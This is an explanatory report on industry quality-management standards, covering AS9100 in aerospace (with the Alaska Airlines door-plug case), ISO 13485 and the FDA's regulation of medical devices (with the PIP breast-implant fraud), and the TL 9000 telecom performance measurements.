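The IAQG's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) puts the full revision in the first quarter of 2027, and Lube (2026), in *EN 9100 on the Verge of Change*, expected it in late 2026 or early 2027. Firms are still certifying to the old edition, Revision D. Halldale's *AS9100 Certification Opens Global Aerospace Supply Chain*, a trade-news item, reports that the Turkish company HAVELSAN is earning a certificate to that edition.

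Harvey (2025) writes in *Embracing Changes to IAQG Aerospace Standards* that IA9100 will adopt ISO 9001:2026 in full as its core. Plante reports that industry reviewers in the Americas generally opposed new requirements on culture and ethics, because auditors would interpret them inconsistently and could not practically check them. The new ISO 9001 still includes such a duty, and IA9100's writers cannot drop it without giving up the link to the base text.

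### Five added controls

Suppose a small firm makes an aluminium bracket that holds a hydraulic pipe inside a wing. Five of the additions in AS9100 would affect the firm most.

**Configuration management** means knowing exactly what a product consists of and keeping its documents accurate. If engineers move a hole in the bracket by two millimetres, the drawing goes from revision B to revision C, and somebody has to decide which aircraft gets the first new bracket. AS9100 requires a process that controls each product's identity, implements approved changes, and keeps the design and acceptance documents consistent with the actual product.

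ISO 9001 has clauses on changes and on traceability but does not tie them together as AS9100 does. The requirement is easy to fail. An auditor can take a bracket from the shelf and compare its revision with the order. If the order calls for revision C, the part is revision B and nobody authorised the exception, the auditor has a finding.

**First article inspection** is a full check of one item from the first production run. The firm numbers every feature on the drawing, measures each one on the sample and records the results along with the material and any special treatments. A separate standard, 9102, sets out the forms. The firm must repeat the inspection when a change to the design, process or tooling invalidates the results. An auditor can fail a firm for leaving a numbered feature without a measurement, or for moving the job to a new machine without a new inspection.

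The inspection is strict about completeness but does little to test consistency. A process that spoils one bracket in ten will pass a single-item check nine times out of ten. Even if the firm checked five parts, as Ford and GM require of their suppliers every year, all five would be good 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Carmakers address this problem with capability studies, which aerospace has been borrowing. The aerospace standard 9145, first issued in 2016, adapts the car industry's quality planning and part approval. In *A Deeper Dive into Aero Quality*, Harvey and Silvestri (June 2025) expected IA9100 to put more weight on both.

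**Key characteristics** are features whose variation significantly affects a part's fit, performance, service life or manufacture. The position of the bracket's hole might be one, because a small error would strain the pipe. Once a designer has named a key characteristic, the firm must control its variation, and standard 9103 explains how. An auditor who finds a key characteristic on the drawing and no control over it in the workshop can record a nonconformity. The auditor would find it much harder to fail a designer for naming too few, because that takes an engineering judgement about the part.

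The term is also easy to confuse with safety, though a feature can be "key" merely because it slows down assembly. Plante notes that the Americas reviewers urgently wanted to keep product safety separate from such characteristics.

**Counterfeit parts** are a danger in aerospace because aircraft stay in service for decades, long after some electronic components have gone out of production, and buyers then turn to brokers. Revision D requires a process to keep counterfeit and suspect parts out of the product. Specific measures, such as buying from authorised sources, testing parts and quarantining suspect ones, are in a note, and an auditor cannot fail a firm for ignoring a note. A firm fails if it has no process or breaks its own rules, for example by buying from a broker when its procedure forbids it. This makes a firm with a lax procedure less likely to fail an audit than one that sometimes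 misses a step in a strict procedure.

Harvey and Silvestri expected the new edition to require checks on the source of critical components. The Americas reviewers also complained that some requirements converted from notes were too burdensome.

Product safety also got its own clause in 2016. A firm must have processes to assure safety throughout a product's life, but the examples (assessing hazards, managing safety-critical items, reporting events, training people) are again in a note rather than in the requirement itself. Staff must also know how their work contributes to safety, which an auditor can test by asking them. Otherwise, to record a finding, the auditor must show that the firm has no process or does not follow it.

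Much of the difficulty comes from the phrases "as appropriate" and "as applicable". The clauses on configuration, counterfeits and safety all apply as "appropriate" to the organisation, and reviewers from the Americas told the IAQG that both phrases were confusing, because the standard does not make clear how far a firm may tailor it. A maker of simple brackets can argue that a missing control was not appropriate for it, and the auditor has no text to settle the matter.

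Harvey and Silvestri describe more concrete planned safety changes, including anonymous internal reporting of hazards and a record of near misses, and an auditor could ask to see either.

### More documents above and below

The IAQG intends 9100 to reduce or eliminate requirements unique to one organisation, but the standard has not entirely done so. Engine makers now have a supplement, SAE International's *AESQ Quality Management System Requirements for Aero Engine Design and Production Organizations* (2025), which adds 73 pages to 9100 and 9145 and binds any firm whose customer includes it in a purchase order. In 2025 the IAQG's defence team set up a working group to harmonise customers' contract requirements, which suggests that those requirements have multiplied too.

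There are also versions for particular trades, 9110 for maintenance and 9120 for distributors. The IAQG is drafting 9150 as a certifiable standard for suppliers of low-complexity products, which might suit the bracket maker better. These documents come mostly from shared committees, unlike the carmakers' separate lists, so a supplier at least gets the same wording from every customer.

### Buyers who oversee the auditors

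The aerospace industry kept ordinary accreditation and added a second layer of supervision by its own companies. Teams from member firms visit certification bodies and accreditation bodies to check their work. In 2025, teams in Japan and South Korea completed all 21 of their oversight visits to domestic certification bodies, according to the annual report. A Boeing employee is the sponsor of 9104-1, the standard that governs certification programmes.

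Until 2026, separate regional bodies decided who was competent to audit. The IAQG has taken over these decisions to reduce variation between the bodies. Plexus' *IAQG Authentication* (2026), a guide from an auditor-training firm, dates the change to a resolution of 15 June 2026. Existing auditors had from 24 June to 27 August to apply for recognition, and the IAQG now lists only auditors it has recognised and permits only them to audit.

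The group's database, OASIS, holds the certificates and audit records, so a buyer can look up a supplier there instead of relying on a paper certificate. At the end of 2012 it listed 14,300 certified sites. In 2025 certification bodies issued 1,792 first-time 9100 certificates and 5,301 renewals.

Since April 2025, the database has also produced a report after each audit that ranks the firm against anonymous peers of similar size and structure. It issued more than 22,000 of these reports in the first year. NSF's *Exploring the Impact of IA9101 and IA9104 on Your AS9100 Certification* describes the report as a tool for the certified organisation. A ranking of named suppliers would be more useful to buyers, but it would give suppliers a stronger reason to dispute every finding.

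This supervision is closer than ISO 9001 gets, and it comes from companies whose aircraft depend on the parts. But the audited firm still chooses and pays its certification body, and experiments on auditors' pay suggest that this arrangement affects what auditors report. The IAQG also has a financial interest, since it earns money from certification. Its income rose in 2025 largely because of a new fee for the digital reports.

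The revised audit rules, which the IAQG planned to release in the first half of 2026, tighten some requirements and loosen others. Harvey describes a planning session between auditor and client 120 days before each audit, and extra audit time for firms that must also meet standards such as 9145. But auditors will no longer have to examine purchasing every year, and they may do up to half of an audit remotely, up from 30%. A firm with an excellent record can already cut its yearly audit time by about half, although NSF warns that qualifying often costs more than it saves.

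### What Spanish firms reported

There is little research on whether the standard improves anything. In 2017, three management researchers published what they described as a first attempt. Between October 2011 and January 2012, they sent a questionnaire to the quality directors of all 317 firms they could identify in the Spanish aerospace industry. They received 126 usable replies, 91 of them from firms that had adopted EN 9100. The directors rated the benefits for organisation, day-to-day operations, staff, finance and sales, and customer relations on a scale of 1 to 5. The researchers used linear regression to test whether the ratings varied with the firm's size, how long it had used the standard, and whether its motives were mainly internal (to work better) or external (to satisfy customers).

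Firm size made no significant difference. Firms that had used EN 9100 for more than three years rated all five benefits higher, by 1.1 points for organisation and by 0.5 to 0.8 for the others. Firms with internal motives rated the benefits for operations and staff about 0.7 points higher. The three factors together explained 20% to 28% of the variation in ratings.

The result for experience is less reliable than it looks, because about 88% of the adopters had used the standard for more than five years, leaving at most about eleven firms in the group with three years or less. The researchers also counted motive as significant for organisation and customer relations, although the p-values, 0.067 and 0.059, were just above the usual limit of 0.05.

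The more serious problem is that the survey asked quality directors how much good their own quality system had done, a source of bias the researchers acknowledged. It collected no figures on defects, late deliveries or accidents. Firms that gained little may also have dropped the standard, which would make the long-standing users look better. The finding about motives does agree with most research on ISO 9001, where firms that seek the certificate only to satisfy customers tend to gain less from it.

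### The door plug

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 a few minutes after it left Portland, Oregon. All 177 people on board survived, eight of them with minor injuries. The panel was a door plug, which fills the opening for an emergency exit that planes with fewer seats do not need. Four bolts stop the plug from sliding upwards out of its fittings. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that all four were already missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft.

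Spirit AeroSystems, then an independent supplier, built the fuselage in Wichita, Kansas, and it reached Boeing's factory in Renton with faulty rivets beside the door plug. In September 2023 Boeing workers removed the plug's bolts and opened it so that Spirit's staff could replace the rivets. Only one of the 24 people on the door team had opened a plug before, and that person was on holiday. Boeing's rules required a removal record, which would have triggered an inspection once the parts were back in place, but nobody made one. Workers closed the plug without the bolts, and the new interior hid the mistake. The aircraft flew for about two months before the plug came off.

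In its 2025 report, the NTSB found that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to provide enough training, guidance and oversight for workers to follow the removal process consistently. It also blamed the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for surveillance that failed to make Boeing fix repeated problems with that process.

The FAA had meanwhile spent six weeks auditing 737 MAX production at Boeing and Spirit. In March 2024 it announced that it had found multiple alleged failures to comply with quality-control requirements, including, at Boeing, failures in manufacturing process control, parts handling and storage, and product control. Boeing failed 33 of 89 product audits and Spirit failed 7 of 13, according to FAA slides that the *New York Times* obtained. Auditors saw Spirit mechanics check a door seal with a hotel key card and use dish soap as a lubricant, and the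 work instructions were too vague to show whether either was allowed.

Both companies are voting members of the IAQG, and a Spirit employee sponsors standard 9145, but membership does not establish whether an AS9100 certificate covered the Renton or the Wichita factory in September 2023. Spirit probably had one, since large aircraft makers generally require it of suppliers. Boeing builds airliners under an FAA production certificate, which requires a quality system that meets the FAA's own regulations. The accident is therefore better evidence about what the standard requires than about how well certification bodies enforce it.

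AS9100 covers the failed step. An aircraft missing four bolts that its documents show violates the configuration clause, and the standard also requires evidence that a firm has completed all production and inspection work as planned. First article inspection and key characteristics would not have helped, because the design was sound and the assembly process could produce a properly bolted plug. The fault arose during a repair on one aircraft.

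An auditor would still have had trouble catching it. Sampling the removal records on file turns up only the removals that somebody recorded. To find a missing record, the auditor has to start on the factory floor, pick an aircraft with a panel open and ask for the paperwork. The FAA's auditors found the key card by watching people work. Remote auditing makes that kind of check harder.

Boeing's removal process had been going wrong for years, and its own audits and the FAA's had recorded the failures. AS9100 requires firms to correct the causes of nonconformities and check whether the correction worked, so an auditor could have used these records, without relying on luck, to write a finding that the same failure had recurred after several corrective actions. The FAA had similar evidence and the legal power to act on it, but used that power only after the accident, when it barred Boeing from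 building more than 38 of the aircraft a month.

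## Medical devices: ISO 13485 and its separation from ISO 9001

Medical device makers also began with a supplement to ISO 9001 but ended up with a separate standard, ISO 13485, mainly because governments enforce it. A carmaker that dislikes a supplier's work can buy elsewhere, but a government needs legal grounds to take a faulty pacemaker off the market, and a clause about customer satisfaction does not provide them.

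### From supplement to separate standard

ISO published the first edition of ISO 13485 in 1996 under the title "Particular Requirements for the Application of ISO 9001", and firms had to use the two documents together. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, was revising its own manufacturing rules at the time. Congress had given it power over the design stage in 1990, after finding that faulty design caused a significant proportion of recalls. In the preamble to its latest rule, FDA (2024) says it worked with the ISO committee to keep the American text consistent with ISO 9001:1994 and the draft of ISO 13485.

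The 2000 edition of ISO 9001 upset this arrangement, as it did QS-9000. It gave more weight to customer satisfaction and continual improvement, and neither works well as a legal requirement. Patients can be satisfied with a device that is harming them, since they can't feel a hip implant shedding metal in its first years. Any change to a tested device or process can invalidate the earlier tests, and some changes need the regulator's approval, so a legal duty to improve continually would add work and sometimes danger.

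The second edition of ISO 13485, published in 2003, was therefore a standalone standard. It reproduced much of ISO 9001:2000 but dropped the aims of customer satisfaction and continual improvement. Instead, a firm had to show that it had met its customers' requirements and kept its quality system effective. Its priorities were safe devices and compliance with the law. Under the new standard, a firm could claim conformity to ISO 9001 only if it also met the parts that the committee had left out.

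Since then the two texts have also diverged on paperwork. *The Differences and Similarities between ISO 9001:2015 and ISO 13485:2016* (Swanson, 2022), a consultant's paper published by the certification body BSI, lists the requirements that ISO 13485 kept when ISO 9001 became more flexible. A device maker must still have a quality manual and a named management representative. It must also keep a file for each type of device, a record of how the design developed, and procedures for handling complaints and reporting to regulators. ISO 9001:2015 lets a firm decide which documents it needs. An auditor can more easily show that a required complaint procedure is missing than that a firm chose too few documents.

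ISO revised the medical standard again in 2016, only months after publishing a new ISO 9001, but it was responding to changes in the law. Hoxey, who spoke for the ISO committee in an interview covered in RAPS's *New ISO 13485*, said that industry and regulators both wanted a new edition because several countries had changed their device laws since 2003.

### Two definitions of risk

ISO 13485 defines risk by how likely harm is and how severe it would be. ISO 14971, the standard for managing the risks of medical devices, uses the same definition and defines harm as injury to people or damage to property or the environment.

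ISO 31000, the general guideline on risk management, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". ISO 9000, the vocabulary that accompanies ISO 9001, shortens this to "effect of uncertainty". The effect can be good or bad, and the organisation chooses the objectives.

In an invented example, a firm has 10,000 drug pumps in hospitals, each used for 50 treatments a year. A valve in the pump sticks once in every 50,000 treatments and releases too much of the drug, which causes ten overdoses a year. One in ten of these overdoses seriously injures the patient. Each year the corner of the screen also cracks on 2% of the pumps, which annoys hospitals but doesn't affect the readings or the dose.

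The valve comes first under the ISO 13485 definition because it causes one serious injury a year. The cracked screens cause no harm, so their number makes no difference.

Suppose the firm applies the general definition and its objective is annual profit. An injury costs it €150,000 on average in compensation. Replacing 200 screens at €400 each costs €80,000, and the complaints create a 10% chance of losing a contract worth €1 million a year in profit, an expected loss of €100,000. The screens now rank first because their total expected cost is €180,000.

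| | Sticking valve | Cracked screen |
|---|---|---|
| Faults a year | 10 overdoses | 200 screens |
| Serious injuries a year | 1 | 0 |
| Expected cost to the firm | €150,000 | €180,000 |
| Rank by harm | First | Second |
| Rank by effect on profit | Second | First |

The general definition does not always lead to this result. A firm whose first objective is to injure nobody would rank the valve first under either definition. A firm that added the cost of a possible recall to its estimate might do the same, but then the patient's safety would depend on the accountants' forecast. The medical definition is valuable to a regulator mainly because it removes the choice of objective. Swanson similarly argues that the ISO 9000 wording, by dropping the direct link to harm, could let business risks influence decisions about which risks are acceptable.

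The medical definition determines what counts as a risk, but under ISO 14971 each firm sets its own criteria, within the law, for how much risk is acceptable. One serious injury in 500,000 treatments might meet one firm's criteria and fail another's. A regulator can challenge a firm's criteria as too lax, but the definition alone can't settle whether they are.

ISO 13485 also uses the word "risk" slightly more broadly than its definition suggests. According to its introduction, risk refers to the safety or performance of the device or to meeting legal requirements. FDA relied on that statement when it refused a request to add regulatory obligations to the definition, and it kept ISO's wording unchanged.

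### The dispute over the Harmonized Structure

ISO had meanwhile begun to require the Harmonized Structure, whose core text included the general definition of risk. The committee for medical devices asked ISO's Technical Management Board for a waiver and got one, according to Medtech Insight's *An Unnecessary Editorial Revision*. The committee based the 2016 edition of ISO 13485 on ISO 9001:2008, which ISO had already replaced.

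The board soon reconsidered. It cut the review interval for ISO 13485 from ISO's usual five years to three and asked the committee to consider a revision that would conform to the structure. Wil Vargas, the committee's secretary, described both decisions in *Insights on Upcoming Revisions to ISO 13485* (Mulero, 2018). The review was due in February 2019, when device makers would have just finished moving to the 2016 edition.

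The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, agreed in Beijing in September 2018 to send ISO a position statement (IMDRF, *Meeting Outcome Statement*, 2018). The committee also surveyed device makers, but with little openness to revising the standard. Medtech Insight's *ISO Wants To Tinker With Quality Systems Standard 13485:2016* quotes Kim Trautman, one of the committee's delegates, as saying the survey's purpose was "to justify why no immediate revision is desired".

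The most forceful objection came from the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP), in which the regulators of the United States, Canada, Brazil, Japan and Australia accept a single audit based on ISO 13485. David Boudreau, a Canadian official who chaired its council of regulators, wrote to the committee on 5 November 2018. He objected partly to the timing, because Canada would make the programme compulsory in January and a new text would mean rewriting the audit method and retraining the auditors for no real technical gain. Mulero (2018), in *MDSAP Consortium Sparks Debate Over Upcoming Revisions to ISO 13485:2016*, adds that Health Canada already expected some firms to stop selling in Canada to avoid the programme.

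Boudreau's other argument, which would apply at any time, is that the common structure brings in ideas such as business risk, which device regulators have no authority over. A regulator that adopted such a text as law could appear to overreach. It might then have to exclude those clauses, or regulators might write their own version. Either response would split the medical standard, even as the common structure made ISO's other standards more uniform.

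That argument is strong against the shared definitions but weaker against the shared layout, because renumbering clauses would be a nuisance without extending anybody's powers. The board's rules covered both, however, and its case for uniformity was weak in this industry because, as Swanson notes, most device makers have no specific need for ISO's other management system standards.

RAPS's *CDRH proposes new IMDRF work item on standards* reported that ISO had postponed the review after regulators objected, and quoted a speaker named Linders, who thought the chance of substantive change "minimal". Swanson describes feedback from industry and other interested parties as nearly unanimous against a revision. ISO confirmed the 2016 text, as the regulators had wanted.

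ISO reviewed and confirmed the third edition again in 2025, and the standard's catalogue page (ISO, 2016) still lists it as current. TÜV NORD's *ISO 13485:2016 reconfirmed* (2026), a certification body's notice to clients, states that the text will not change until April 2030. That date is best treated as when the next review is expected, because a committee can start a revision earlier if its members agree, though there is no sign that this committee wants to. A presentation from Standards Norway lists "No revision to ISO 13485" among the highlights of its current work.

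The committee is instead writing an interpretation guide, ISO/TS 23485, which explains the intent of each requirement and gives examples of how to meet it. The guide does not add, remove or change any requirements, according to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *ISO/CD TS 23485* (2026). The draft passed its committee stage in July 2026. ISO 13485 itself remains based on the 2008 edition of ISO 9001.

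The gap between ISO 13485 and ISO 9001 will widen with ISO 9001:2026. ISO 13485 has no counterpart to ISO's 2024 amendment on climate change or to the new duties on culture and ethics. Trevino says the medical committee usually waits one revision cycle, tests whether regulators will accept a new idea, and adopts a narrower version. He expects the next ISO 13485 to borrow some of the new concepts but keep its own structure.

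### Has the split caused a conflict?

Swanson found that, more than six years after ISO 9001 adopted the common structure, firms were using both standards together without significant problems, because the standards' requirements don't contradict each other. For example, a firm can ask whether its customers are satisfied and also check that its devices are safe. ISO 13485 has an annex that matches its clauses to those of ISO 9001:2015, so a supplier that wants both certificates can run one quality system.

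Swanson advises device makers as a consultant, and his publisher sells certification to both standards. But his claim holds up when checked against the texts. The pump maker in the example can satisfy both definitions of risk by ranking faults according to harm when they could hurt a patient, and according to profit when they couldn't.

Compatible requirements do not make the certificates interchangeable, however. A supplier of plastic tubing that sells to hospitals and carmakers still has to meet both sectors' additional requirements. Swanson also concedes that the standards' different aims could make an organisation's goals diverge slightly. Writing in 2022, before the new edition of ISO 9001, he expected both standards to go into revision in 2024 or 2025, but only ISO 9001 did.

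This helps explain the disagreement with ISO's board. The regulators worried that ISO 9001 contained requirements they could not lawfully enforce, and this objection applied even if the standard did not contradict their rules. A similar problem later arose with the European quality standard for high-risk AI and led to a similar choice.

### ISO 13485 becomes US law

For almost thirty years, an American device maker that exported had to satisfy two similar sets of rules, FDA's 1996 regulation at home and ISO 13485 abroad. FDA proposed to merge them in February 2022 and published the final rule, the Quality Management System Regulation, two years later. It took effect on 2 February 2026. The regulation is short because it incorporates the 2016 edition of ISO 13485 by reference, which gives ISO's wording the force of federal law. FDA estimated the net saving at about $532 million a year.

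A firm that violates a requirement of the standard can now be breaking the law. Under the regulation, failure to comply makes a device legally "adulterated", and both the device and the person responsible are subject to regulatory action. FDA agreed with commenters that the explanatory notes in ISO 13485 help readers understand the requirements but impose no legal duties.

FDA added requirements where it found ISO 13485 too thin or inconsistent with American law:

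- **Labels.** Someone must check each label for the correct device identifier, expiry date, and storage, handling and processing instructions before release. FDA noted that many recalls involve labelling and that automatic readers had missed errors. A firm may use such readers, but a person has to examine a sample of what they passed.
- **Complaints and servicing.** The regulation lists what the records must contain, such as the date of a complaint, the device's identifier and any correction.
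- **Traceability.** ISO's detailed tracing rules for implants now also apply to devices that support or sustain life, if a failure could reasonably be expected to cause significant injury.
- **Terms.** The standard's introduction refers to "safety and performance". American law requires devices to be safe and effective, so FDA reads the phrase that way.

These requirements are easy to fail, and most came from the old regulation. FDA also gave up one such requirement, a 1996 rule that every design review include someone with no direct responsibility for the stage under review. ISO 13485 requires representatives of the functions concerned and other specialists, who could all have worked on the design. FDA accepted the looser wording for harmonisation and said it gave firms adequate flexibility. An inspector who finds a review without an independent member no longer has a clear ground for a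 finding.

The most contentious change let inspectors routinely see a firm's internal audits, its audits of suppliers and its management reviews, which the old regulation had shielded. Several commenters warned that reports would become less complete or less useful. FDA answered that other countries' regulators and the MDSAP auditors already saw these records. That is a good answer on cost, but reports may still become less candid, since an auditor who knows that a government inspector may read a report has a reason to soften it. The aerospace industry's anonymous rankings avoid some of this problem by showing results only to the audited firm.

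### Why the inspectors stayed

Many commenters asked FDA to accept an ISO 13485 certificate in place of an inspection, but FDA refused. It does not supervise the bodies that issue ordinary certificates or evaluate their audit reports. It also cannot be sure that their audits cover its separate rules on reporting injuries, announcing corrections, and tracking and identifying devices. FDA also will not issue certificates itself.

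FDA does accept some MDSAP audits in place of its routine inspections. Those auditors are also private organisations, but the participating regulators assess them before they can take part and continue to oversee them. FDA also uses the audit report, which describes what the auditors found, rather than the certificate, which only records that the firm passed. The objection is therefore to private audits without regulatory oversight, and carmakers supervise their own certification bodies for similar reasons.

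FDA replaced its inspection method on the day the regulation took effect. It had released the new inspection manual three days earlier, on 30 January, although it had promised one in 2024, according to a law firm note, Ropes & Gray's *A QMSR State of Mind* (2026). The manual covers inspections before approval, routine inspections and those prompted by a suspected problem (Mullen and Baumhardt, *Understanding FDA's Risk-Based Inspection Model Under QMSR*, 2026).

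Risk management is still the top reason inspectors cite firms under the quality rules, according to an FDA official quoted in RAPS's *Risk management systems should be constantly evolving, FDA official says* (2026). This shows that firms can fail a requirement to manage the risk of harm, at least when the law backs the inspector's finding, but it does not show that devices have become safer. By October, industry was coming around to the regulation after some initial nervousness, according to RAPS's *QMSR* (2026).

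Because the regulation incorporates the 2016 edition specifically, a new ISO 13485 would not bind American firms until FDA had evaluated it and, if it chose to adopt it, changed the regulation. The last such change took four years from proposal to effective date. Trevino argues that how fast the international standard can change now depends partly on FDA's willingness to revise its regulation again. If ISO updated the standard without FDA, exporters would again face two sets of rules.

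### The PIP breast implants

Europe leaves more of this work to certification bodies. To sell a high-risk device in the European Union, a manufacturer must get a certificate from a notified body, a certification body that a national government has designated. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body. The European edition of ISO 13485 is a harmonised standard under the current Medical Device Regulation, so a manufacturer that follows it gets a legal presumption that its quality system conforms to the regulation (Citeline, *Updated Version Of EN ISO 13485 Now Officially Harmonized Under MDR*).

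Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, had such a certificate from the German body TÜV Rheinland. For years it filled most of its implants with a cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel in its approved design. About 300,000 to 400,000 women worldwide received PIP implants, which ruptured more often than other brands.

TÜV Rheinland had assessed PIP's quality system and examined the design file, which named the approved gel. It visited the company eight times between November 1998 and November 2008, according to the European Court of Justice's judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017). It announced every visit in advance, never inspected the company's business records and never had an implant tested. PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the auditors arrived, and its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later admitted to police that he had ordered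 the deception. In March 2010, the French regulator's inspectors followed up reports of ruptures and found the silicone at the factory. The company collapsed, and a French court sentenced Mas to four years in prison in 2013.

ISO 13485 covered this failure, since it requires a maker of implants to check what it buys and to record the materials in each device. But the maker writes those records itself, so a dishonest firm can falsify them. To catch PIP, an auditor needed evidence that PIP did not control, or a chemical test of the gel. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her PIP implants removed in 2012, argued in her claim for damages that the delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the substitution.

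Suppose a firm sells 100,000 implants that each hold 300 grams of gel, but its approved supplier has invoiced it for only 10 tonnes. The implants need 30 tonnes, so two-thirds of them must contain something else. (These figures are illustrative, not PIP's.) An auditor could do this calculation in an afternoon, but only with access to the accounts, which a review of quality procedures does not normally include.

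The court ruled on 16 February 2017 that the EU's device directive did not generally require notified bodies to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But if evidence suggested that a device might not comply, the notified body had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court also held that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but it left national law to decide whether a patient could claim damages from one. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim that June because nothing had given TÜV Rheinland cause for suspicion. In France, however, the Paris court of appeal found the company negligent in 2021.

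The ruling is a reasonable reading of the directive, but it left a weak safeguard against fraud, because a notified body had to look harder only once it had evidence of a problem, and PIP's staff worked to hide any. There had been at least one public warning. In 2000, when PIP wanted to sell saline-filled implants in the United States, an FDA investigator visited the factory, and the agency then sent PIP a warning letter about serious departures from FDA manufacturing rules. The letter concerned a different product, so American inspectors might well have missed the industrial silicone too, but it was evidence that PIP's quality controls were weak a decade before the factory closed.

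European rules had begun to change before the ruling. In 2013 the European Commission recommended that notified bodies visit manufacturers without notice at least once every three years and compare the quantity of approved raw material with the number of finished devices. The Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, requires unannounced audits at least once every five years, and auditors must test a sample of devices or of material from production. PIP's fraud lasted about a decade, so auditors visiting even once every five years would probably have caught it.

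## Telecoms: TL 9000 and shared performance measurements

TL 9000, the telecoms industry's version of ISO 9001, requires certified firms to send performance figures to a central database every month. Each firm can then see how it compares with other certified firms, but it cannot see their names. ANAB's *TL 9000*, a page from the US accreditation body, describes the standard as unique in requiring auditable data from every certified company.

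### Why telephone companies wanted common figures

For decades, Bell Laboratories and later Bell Communications Research (Bellcore) set quality standards for American telephone equipment, and they had their own measurements of hardware and software quality before ISO 9001 existed. In the late 1990s, deregulation was opening the market, and competing firms saw that they had the same quality problems. Telephone companies and their suppliers formed the Quality Excellence for Suppliers of Telecommunications (QuEST) Forum in 1998 to write a shared standard. It merged into the Telecommunications Industry Association (TIA), an American trade association, on 1 November 2017 and is now called TIA QuEST Forum.

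According to TIA QuEST Forum's *About TL 9000*, the founders' goals included reducing the number of standards in the industry, as Detroit's carmakers had done with QS-9000, and defining measurements of cost and performance that would show whether a quality system was working. Quality Digest's July 1999 article *21st Century Quality* explains that uniform measurements would track performance from the customer's point of view and allow reliable comparisons across the industry. Telephone companies had good reason to want these measurements, because a switch, the machine that routes calls, can serve thousands of people for many years, and inspecting it on delivery reveals little about how often it will fail.

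*What are TL9000 and QuEST*, an early post on a discussion board for quality specialists, reports the QuEST Forum's estimate that TL 9000 could affect more than 10,000 suppliers. Firms certified to ISO 9001, QS-9000 or Bellcore's scheme could convert their certificates to TL 9000.

### Two handbooks and one database

TL 9000 consists of two books. The Requirements Handbook keeps the text of ISO 9001 and adds to it. Its 2016 edition contains all of ISO 9001:2015 plus 84 further requirements, according to the QuEST Forum. The Measurements Handbook defines the figures that firms must report. The main ones are these:

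| Measurement | What it records |
|---|---|
| Problem reports | Faults that customers report, by severity, relative to the number of units |
| Fix response time | Percentage of reported problems that the firm fixes on time |
| On-time delivery | Percentage of orders that arrive on the date the customer requested, and on the date the firm promised |
| Outages | Number and length of failures per unit per year |
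| Returns | Hardware that customers send back, relative to the number of units shipped |

A firm assigns each of its products to a category, which determines the measurements it must report. It needs at least three months of data to get a certificate, according to TIA's *TL 9000*, an article promoting the standard. It then submits data every month through a website, by typing in the figures, uploading a template or connecting its own computers.

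The University of Texas at Dallas runs the database and guarantees the firms' anonymity. Auditors from the certification body check that the figures match the firm's products and the scope of its certificate (TIA QuEST Forum's *TL 9000 Registration*). The system issues a time-stamped receipt for each required submission, so an auditor can easily check that a firm has complied by asking for the year's twelve receipts.

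The university turns the data into reports that give the average, best and worst result in each category. According to TIA QuEST Forum's page *PDRs*, members get these reports free every month, while other firms must pay. Every certified firm gets a free annual report, but non-members can see only their own categories. The handbook also requires certified firms to compare their results with the industry's.

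Some categories have too few firms for a report. With only two firms, each could work out the other's figures by subtracting its own from the total. In 2015 the Forum was looking for similar categories to use in place of those with fewer than three participants.

### One outage, worked through

Suppose a manufacturer has 100 switches in service. In one month, half of one switch fails for 30 minutes. The manufacturer first weights the length of the outage by the share of the switch that failed:

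30 minutes × 0.5 = 15 weighted minutes

It then divides by the number of switches and multiplies by 12 to convert a monthly figure into a yearly one:

12 × 15 / 100 = 1.8 minutes per switch per year

The method comes from TIA's *TL 9000 Quality Management System Measurements Handbook SONE Examples* (2019). The manufacturer also reports the unweighted frequency of outages. Here that is 12 × 1 / 100, or 0.12 outages per switch per year, and it would be the same if the whole switch had failed.

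A result of 1.8 minutes is good, since the industry's usual target of 99.999% availability ("five nines") allows about 5.3 minutes a year. But the result depends heavily on the number of switches. If the manufacturer had only four in service, the same fault would give 45 minutes per switch per year, and a month without faults would give zero. Monthly figures from small suppliers are therefore mostly noise. In 2014 the Forum had to adjust its automatic checks for suspicious data because small numbers of outages were setting off false alarms, according to QuEST Forum's annual review, *Insights & Intents* (2015).

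The industry average has the opposite weakness, because large suppliers dominate it. QuEST Forum's *TL 9000 Measurement Outputs and Calculations* explains that the database adds up all the firms' outage minutes and all their units, then divides. Suppose one firm has 990 switches and 99 weighted minutes of outage in a month, or 1.2 minutes per switch per year. Another has 10 switches and 15 weighted minutes, or 18 minutes per switch per year. The industry average is 12 × 114 / 1,000, or about 1.4 minutes, which fairly describes the typical switch but not the typical supplier.

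### Rules for counting

Two suppliers with identical outages can report different figures unless they agree on what to count. Any comparison of AI developers' incident and evaluation data would have the same problem. TIA QuEST Forum's *Q&A*, which answers firms' questions about outages, gives an idea of how much suppliers have to agree on.

An outage counts only if it lasts more than 15 seconds. One supplier's contract excluded outages shorter than three minutes, and another supplier's customer wanted to count a ten-second outage. In both cases, the Forum answered that no contract can change the rules for data sent to the database. A customer can still ask for a separate report on its own terms.

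There are two main outage measures. One covers loss of service to users, however few are affected. The other covers the equipment, including functions that callers never notice, such as alarms. It usually ignores small losses, and for some equipment the threshold is 5% of capacity.

The threshold can make a large difference. One telephone company described a 943-minute outage that removed 4% of capacity for the first 937 minutes and 14% for the last six. Only the last six minutes count towards the equipment measure, giving 0.84 weighted minutes. Weighting the whole outage the same way gives 38.3 minutes, more than 45 times as much. In another answer, the Forum ruled that an outage over the threshold continues until the equipment is fully working again. On that reading, the whole outage would count if the 14% loss had come first, so the rules still leave some room for disagreement.

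The rules also determine who is responsible for an outage. If a supplier offers a free software patch and the customer chooses not to install it, later outages from that fault count as the customer's. Outages still count as the supplier's while the customer tests the patch for a normal length of time, or if the customer would have to buy a new release to get the fix.

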